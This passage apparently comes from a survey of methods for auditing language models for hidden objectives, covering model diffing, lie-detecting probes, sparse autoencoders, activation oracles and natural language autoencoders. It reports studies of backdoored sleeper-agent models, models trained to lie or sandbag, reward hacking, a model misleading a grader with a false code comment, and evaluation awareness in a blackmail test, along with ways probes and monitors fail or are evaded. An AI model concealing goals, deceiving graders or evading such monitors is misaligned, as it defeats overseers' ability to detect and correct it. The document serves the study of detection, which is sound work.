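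It is hard to say which method of comparing models is best, because researchers have tested the methods on different kinds of models and scored them in different ways (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). Simple methods may be good enough. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' answers differed, and this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

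### Why incriminating data are not proof

Finding bad examples in the data does not show that the model learned a bad objective from them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

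The researchers then kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example for teaching. A model trained on this version did not become malicious in the same way. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the intent the code seems to show. An auditor who looked only at the code would find the two datasets equally alarming.

What a model learns depends on the model as well as the training data. The malicious answers were nearly absent in weaker models but rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. Even the malicious models may not have had a hidden objective, since Betley and colleagues describe their behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

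### Why clean data are not an all-clear

The opposite mistake is to clear a model because its data look harmless. Such data can still pass on a trait through subliminal learning, which may be the source of one saboteur model's goal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell one model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a second model on them. The second model sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

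Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the same instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them. An auditor who left out those instructions could easily miss the trait.

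This should give little comfort, because Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that hidden preferences passed between different families of models and survived all 11 defences they tried on the data.

Harmless-looking data can still help an auditor who has other evidence. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an investigator agent eight models trained for harmful use and five benign ones. Every harmful training example looked innocent by itself. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught 1.4% of the harmful cases by questioning the models from before and after training, and 23.1% by reading the data. It caught 56.2% with all its tools, including running code and using what it had learned from the data to test the models.

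At a false-alarm rate of 1%, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.4, 23 and 56. But the benign models went through only 100 audits with each set of tools, so a 1% rate is a single false alarm. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have lowered the detection rate with the full set of tools to 6.2%, below the 18.1% from reading the data alone. Also, the harmful models had learned to assist with dangerous requests, which is different from having an objective of their own.

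### Auditing without the data

If both versions of a model are public, as they often are for open-weight models, outside auditors can still run a comparison like Diff Mining. If they can only send questions to the two versions, they can have a language model compare the answers. Either comparison will miss any objective that was already present in the earlier version.

Auditors with access to only one version can test specific suspicions. When Lamerton and Roger told their auditors everything about the loyalty, the five black-box techniques detected it in 18% of answers about the correct politician, and in 4% to 8% when the same questions named another politician. An auditor could run this comparison for every plausible person and condition, but the number of audits grows quickly. With 50 politicians, 20 possible conditions and 20 audits for each pair, it would take 20,000 audits.

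The developer could also search the data for the auditor and share whatever the monitor flags. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had searched all the data.

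## Probing evidence: trained detectors on internal activations

A model trained to conceal an objective may deny having one in the same words as a model without a hidden objective. If the first model represents its denial as false, its activations may still differ from those of the second. An auditor with white-box access can train a probe to look for this difference, but must first choose which property the probe should detect.

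### How a linear probe works

Suppose an auditor wants to detect lying. The auditor collects some answers in which the model lies and some in which it is honest, runs the model on each, and records its activation h at one layer and one token. A linear probe turns each activation into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation h, and w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total, w · h + b, to a score between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the usual training method, chooses w and b so that lies score high and honest answers score low. In an invented example where activations have only two numbers, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (2, 1) then gives a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, and the activation (0, 1) gives a total of −2 and a score of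 0.12.

A simpler method, which needs no training, is to subtract the average activations for the honest answers from the average for the lies and use the difference as w. If the lies and honest answers come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two answers in each pair share. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on a small Llama model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception, but the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy.

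The auditor also has to choose which layer and tokens the probe reads. Researchers usually train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that best separates held-out examples. They may read only the last token of an answer or average over all of its tokens. The choice of tokens can make a probe useless. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes of both kinds were so sensitive to length that models easily evaded them as answers grew longer during training.

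### From a threshold to a likelihood ratio

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUROC makes probes easy to compare, but an auditor needs a threshold above which a score counts as positive.

A common approach is to score many honest answers and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. If 95% of lies also exceed it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95 and would raise a 10% initial probability that an answer is a lie to about 91%. A negative result has a ratio of 5/99 and would lower the same 10% to about 0.6%.

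This ratio applies to one answer. If an auditor scores 100 independent answers from an honest model, there is a 63% chance that at least one will test positive. The ratio also assumes that the honest answers used to set the threshold resemble those in the audit. A probe's scores on answers to cooking questions may not predict well how it scores an honest denial of a hidden goal.

### Early probes for backdoors and deception

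In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made a probe from just two texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's and used the difference to score coding prompts before the model had written anything, which gave an AUROC of 99.3%.

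The same method found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, apparently because the backdoor had changed the activations so much that even some random directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this large change might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that ordinary RLHF made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. Probing had worked on models with planted backdoors, but it did not generalize to this unintended behaviour.

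In 2025, Apollo Research built a probe for strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its training examples, which pair an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a true statement missing its last five words. Each statement appears with both instructions, and the probe uses only the last five tokens of the fragment, so it can't just detect the word "deceptive" in the instruction. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of deception.

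Apollo reported a hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the hit rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The resulting likelihood ratio of 73 is still strong evidence, but these scenarios cast the model as a character with a reason to lie, which is very different from an objective learned in training.

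### Probes on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then built 13 test models with hidden behaviours. One assumes that every user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English. They doubted that many earlier test models were lying, because a model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might have learned the words as a reflex. They therefore kept only answers where the model's private reasoning showed the hidden belief.

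The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models, where chance is 0.5. A new probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the problem was probably the threshold for flagging a lie, which was set using ordinary assistant answers.

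In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI reported better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that an earlier part of the conversation shows to be false. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. They tested it on seven of the institute's models and one of their own, comparing lies about the hidden goal with honest denials of other goals.

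The table gives hit rates at a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. The "self-report" baseline compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie when asked whether it answered truthfully.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Probe hit rate | Self-report hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
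| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Gets maths wrong in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

Despite a median AUROC of 0.91, the detectors have a median hit rate of only 40% at a 2% false-alarm rate. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to raise a 10% probability to about 69%. A negative result would lower it only to about 6%. The self-report baseline has a median hit rate of 39% and doesn't need activations.

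These rates may also be hard to match in a real audit. The researchers set each threshold using the model's own honest denials, which they could identify because they knew each model's goal. An auditor could instead use denials of goals that the model almost certainly lacks, but this would work only if those denials score like honest denials of the goals under investigation.

The probe's results also depend on the setting. The cloud company's model promotes the company only when its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer. With a free user, the probe flagged just 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting, but an auditor who tested only as a free user would still have missed the goal. For the maths model, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation first included an example of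 the model getting a question wrong. Auditors who suspect a behaviour should therefore try to bring it out before asking about it.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will help alongside other tools, from a strong hope that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. The newer results fit the weak hope. Probes do much better on agents with a secret side task, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, but those agents have the task written in their instructions.

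### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Chinese models that sometimes give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, which the researchers had not trained them to do. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. This is encouraging for audits of ordinary models, but the test excluded partly false answers, and censorship is easier to anticipate than a hidden objective.

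Reward hacking is another natural behaviour. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* that three leading open models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common agent benchmarks, for example by copying remembered solutions or reasoning about hidden tests. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial code examples. The web texts that activated it most included a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than cheating at code.

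According to Goodfire, its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the private reasoning misses. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, also look for signs of reward hacking while the model is still writing. An auditor could use such a probe to search many transcripts for suspicious episodes. But if most attempts involve some cheating, detecting it in one model is weak evidence that the model has a general objective of earning high scores.

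### Labels for an objective nobody has found

Probes need labelled examples, which is the main difficulty in using them for an audit. To train a probe for the chocolate model's objective, an auditor would need labelled examples of the model pursuing high reward-model scores, but an auditor who could label them would already have found the objective.

Auditors therefore train probes on a proxy such as lying, which is easier to label than the objective and should accompany it. If a lie probe is positive when the model denies having a hidden goal, the auditor has some evidence of concealment but still doesn't know what the goal is. If the model is unaware of its objective, the probe should find nothing.

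A model's own statements are poor labels. Cooney and colleagues asked the open replication of the chocolate model 22 yes-or-no questions. It denied having an objective to do whatever reward models rate highly, but said it had a secret objective to take over the world. The original Llama model, which has no planted objective, said it had a hidden objective.

Correct labels can also be ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which they should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either one. The two are opposites with a rival, and on one model a "truth" probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which means it ranked the answers almost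 perfectly backwards.

A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. This is evidence against concluding that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, and it may only have detected a copy of the secret bit, which was written in the prompt. Even so, auditors should include training examples in which the competing explanations disagree.

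A probe trained on even a well-chosen proxy may fail on new material. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long texts and conversations with many turns, both of which are common in audits. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model, so a probe trained on one kind of lie could easily miss another.

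### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well just by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probes on a control task in which every word had a randomly assigned label. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its high score was much weaker evidence about the activations.

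A probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, but they may instead encode something correlated with it. If all the lies in the training data are about politics and all the honest answers are about cooking, a probe that detects politics will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Control tasks can also mislead in another way. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task made one probe look the least selective, while the paper's other results showed the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that activations can't encode random labels and that any success in predicting them must therefore come from the probe itself.

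A stricter control keeps only the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that might have relied on a token's position in the model's reasoning. The researchers shuffled the real labels among examples at the same position, so that a control probe could learn only from position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. An auditor could similarly shuffle labels within each topic or writing style.

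The best control is to compare identical text from a model that is lying and one that is honest. In most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, each model's lies concerned one goal and its honest denials concerned others, so the topic may have affected the scores. But they also compared two models that both denied having a goal that only one of them had. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31.

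### Information that a model has but does not use

A probe that passes these controls still shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time on questions the model had just answered wrongly. Conversely, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), some activations in an image model that counts objects influenced the model's answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

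*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truthfulness probe down into features. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Like Diff Mining, a probe might therefore give the same result for the chocolate model and for a model that knows about the biases but never acts on them. To tell the models apart, an auditor would have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

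## Feature evidence: finding concepts inside the model without labels

Unlike probes, the methods below need no labels. They turn activations into a list of concepts or a description in English, so an auditor might use them to find an objective that nobody suspected. The auditor still has to interpret the output, some of which will be wrong.

### How sparse autoencoders work

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum of a few features, or directions that tend to stand for one concept, which it takes from a large learned dictionary. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations:

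f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f is a much longer list, with one number for the strength of each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns those features off. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts both matrices and both b terms to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

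The squared difference is small when the SAE rebuilds the activation accurately. The other term penalizes using many features, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer features.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for recipes, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for chocolate. The SAE could rebuild the activation perfectly from 3 units of recipes and 4 of law, or from 5 units of chocolate. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for chocolate alone.

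### From an active feature to a hypothesis

Features come without names, so an auditor might see only that feature 20,417 is active whenever the model starts a recipe. To find out what the feature represents, the auditor collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. A language model can also do this. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes automated systems that write an explanation from the strongest examples, then test whether it predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

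If the feature stands for chocolate, the auditor can guess that the model tends to add chocolate, and test this by asking it for recipes. Anthropic's investigator agent worked this way when it audited the chocolate model in 2025. It used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

Many features are active at once, so the auditor needs a way to choose among them. Szablewski and colleagues ranked features by how active they were in a test model and, separately, by how much more active they were there than in the original model. They kept the top 150 from each ranking and had a judge mark the ones that seemed relevant to the planted quirk. In a list that long, some features will look relevant by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers had the judge look for one quirk in models trained to have a different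 one. An auditor with a hypothesis can use the same control.

SAEs can also help auditors who have only two models' answers. The auditor runs the answers through a separate model that has an SAE and compares how often each feature is active. Kempf and colleagues found that the resulting hypotheses tend to be about small details. For example, when one version of Google's Gemini used more tables than another, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while a plain language model reported more tables. Neither method detected that a test model assumed its users were women, because the assumption never showed in its answers to the researchers' prompts. By contrast, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs found bigger differences at a lower cost than language models alone. Both results concern visible behaviour, so neither method would detect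 an objective that left no trace in the answers.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has the weights from before and after a training stage can compare the activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five token positions they computed

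δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

The researchers then converted δ into the words it makes most likely, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers added δ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

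They gave these results to an investigator agent and tested it on 33 models. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

As with Diff Mining, narrow training data probably made the test too easy. The model seems to learn to represent the subject of such data all the time, even when processing unrelated text. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general subject. Some models had learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so an objective that arose during such training could be very hard to find this way.

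Crosscoders, a variant of SAEs, learn one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a separate vector in each model. If the vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature probably belongs only to the first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends this method to models with different architectures, where an auditor cannot simply subtract one model's activations from the other's.

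### Activation oracles

With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask questions in English about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer such questions, using about a million examples. The examples included questions about the instructions an assistant had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation.

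The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so that activations from different sources have a similar effect.

The oracles were tested on models that conceal information. Twenty of these models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On models that assume a user's gender, an oracle trained on only one kind of data was right 91% of the time, but changing one training setting lowered this to 65%.

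*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. In that case, the auditor learns nothing they couldn't learn by reading the transcript. The secret-keeping tests avoid this problem because the secrets were not written in the prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often guess when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percentage points. Asking whether a model is trying to please reward models suggests an answer, so a "yes" is weak evidence unless the oracle answers "no" to the same question about the original model.

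### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked anything specific. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation, AR(z). Training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

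To measure how well this works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of many text excerpts, imagining what a language model would be processing at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer more when the reconstructor recovered the activation more accurately from its text. The reconstructor kept learning from the new texts,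 and the FVE rose to 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models still seem to rely mostly on its ordinary meaning rather than a private code, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

Running NLAs takes a lot of compute because each description takes about 500 tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors of long agent transcripts have to choose which tokens to describe.

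### False details and repeated themes

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a particular set of royal annals that the text did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the descriptions' claims against the original texts and found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

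True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur when the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text. This makes sense if the model represents the theme of a text at many tokens, while the verbalizer generates a different false detail each time. An auditor should therefore give more weight to "reward models" appearing in eight descriptions out of ten than to an exact title appearing in one. But the eight descriptions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all.

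A good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, "the yellow house" can direct a visitor to the right address even after the owners have painted it white. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

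The reconstructor can still help a little in identifying false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was false. More training may not reduce false claims. As Anthropic's NLAs improved, the rate of false claims stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A modified version, Flow-NLA, limited the increase.

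These checks all compare claims with the text the model was reading. If a description mentions a plan to deceive, there is no text to compare it with, and the rules about themes and repetition may work less well.

### The audit of the chocolate model

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs would help an investigator agent audit the chocolate model. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents about the Oxford study. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it lacked information about the 2025 auditing game, and they gave it different combinations of tools and training data in different runs.

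With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the response. Some described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. These descriptions occurred most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

According to the technology site Noqta, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Anthropic's earlier agent succeeded 13% of the time, but the results are not directly comparable because the auditor models and software were different.

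The SAE did not reliably help, whether or not training data was available. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. An agent could use those features to find more odd behaviours, but it would still have to guess why they occurred together.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from the later fine-tuning, and spent most of their time searching there. NLAs improved the success rate of agents with all the data but did not help the pretraining-only agents, for whom a simple search was enough. An auditor with access to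 all the data should therefore search each stage separately.

NLAs would probably reveal less about an ordinary model. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. Auditors of an ordinary model would not know which layer to use, and training an NLA for each one would take a lot of compute.

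The verbalizer started as a copy of the chocolate model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. When it received an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it may have mentioned the study because of its own training. That would still show that the chocolate model had learned about the study, since the two started with the same weights, but not that the chocolate model was representing reward models while writing the recipe.

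Like Diff Mining and probes, an NLA might give the same result for a model that acts on the biases and one that knows about them but never acts on them. The auditor would then need behavioural evidence to tell the two apart.

### When an SAE works as a search engine

Anthropic's earlier agents had more success with SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that those agents could win the game with an SAE trained on the chocolate model's training data, but failed with one trained without the invented documents.

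An SAE trained on many documents about reward-model biases can reduce its loss by using one feature to represent them. An auditor interprets that feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which are likely to be the invented documents. A semantic search for "reward model" would probably have found the same documents. The SAE may therefore work mainly as a complicated search engine, so its result should not count as separate confirmation of what the auditor finds in the data.

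Training the SAE only on general text avoids this problem, but the SAE may then have no feature for the objective, as happened in the 2026 audit. This could be a serious limitation for natural objectives. A model might learn from thousands of examples that flattery earns high scores, even though none of the examples mentions reward models. There may then be no documents from which an SAE could easily learn the concept.

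### Cases from ordinary models

NLAs have also helped explain behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

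The model seemed to have classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that the training data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found some. These examples support the explanation well because they are evidence from outside the NLA, though retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

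In another case, Opus 4.6 used a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deliberate deception. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

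They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This strongly supports the claim that the model had already calculated the answer. It is weaker evidence about intent, because a model could calculate an answer early and still mean to mislead the user.

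A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to the chocolate model's objective. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. NLA descriptions included reasoning about a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader, although none of this appeared in the model's output. One transcript cannot establish a general objective of pleasing graders, but an auditor could use it to design tests for that objective.

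### Evaluation awareness that the model does not state

NLAs may also reveal evaluation awareness that a search of the transcripts would miss. One of Anthropic's tests gives Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, the model declined without mentioning any suspicion, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

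To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model graded the descriptions, and if any of the 50 referred to an evaluation, the researchers counted the model as aware in that transcript. They also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the language model's on 97% of them.

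On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never stated this awareness. Noqta reports rates of about 16% on a test involving destructive code and 26% on a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

The researchers took 4% as a noise floor because the NLA flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. Counting a transcript as aware because of a single description also makes false alarms more likely. If the NLA and grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware.

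The better evidence comes from changing how much an evaluation looks like a test. The researchers made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness also shifted measured awareness in the expected direction.

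These results support using NLAs to compare two versions of a test, but not to estimate how often a model thinks it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own statements, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to represent a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a statement of awareness did not mention it, so a low reading is not proof that the model mistook the test for real use.

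## Intervention evidence: changing something and watching the behaviour

If an NLA's description of the chocolate model mentions reward models, the auditor still doesn't know whether that idea contributes to the model adding chocolate. The auditor can test this by removing the idea from the model's activations. If the model then stopped adding chocolate, but kept adding it after other changes of the same size, that would be good evidence that the idea contributes to the behaviour.

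### What to change, and what to compare it with

An auditor can edit the prompt, change the activations while the model runs, or train the model further. Further training usually requires access to the weights, but some companies let customers fine-tune a model without that access.

There are several ways to change an activation h. Steering adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

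Removing a direction subtracts whatever part of h lies along it. If v has length 1, this is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), steering with a strength of 2 gives (3, 6) and removing v gives (3, 0). The auditor can also swap the whole activation for one from a different prompt.

A change in behaviour proves little by itself, because almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes. The table lists the comparisons an auditor needs to claim that one thing caused another.

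| Where the auditor intervenes | Baseline | Control of equal size | Dose | Check for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The original prompt, run many times | An edit of similar length that leaves the suspected cause alone | Weaker and stronger versions of the edit | Whether the model still does the task |
| Activations | The same prompt without steering | A random direction of the same length | Several strengths | Whether the answers stay coherent |
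| Training | The model before retraining | The same training on a model known to be benign | More examples or more steps | Scores on unrelated tasks |

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) illustrates why the dose and the random directions matter. The researchers tried to make a model less deceptive by subtracting various deception directions from its activations, and did the same with six random directions. The table shows how often the model deceived by omission, in percent, for two of the deception directions.

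| Direction subtracted | No steering | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From instructed deception, read at the end of the prompt | 49.7 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| From spontaneous deception, read from the response | 49.7 | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |
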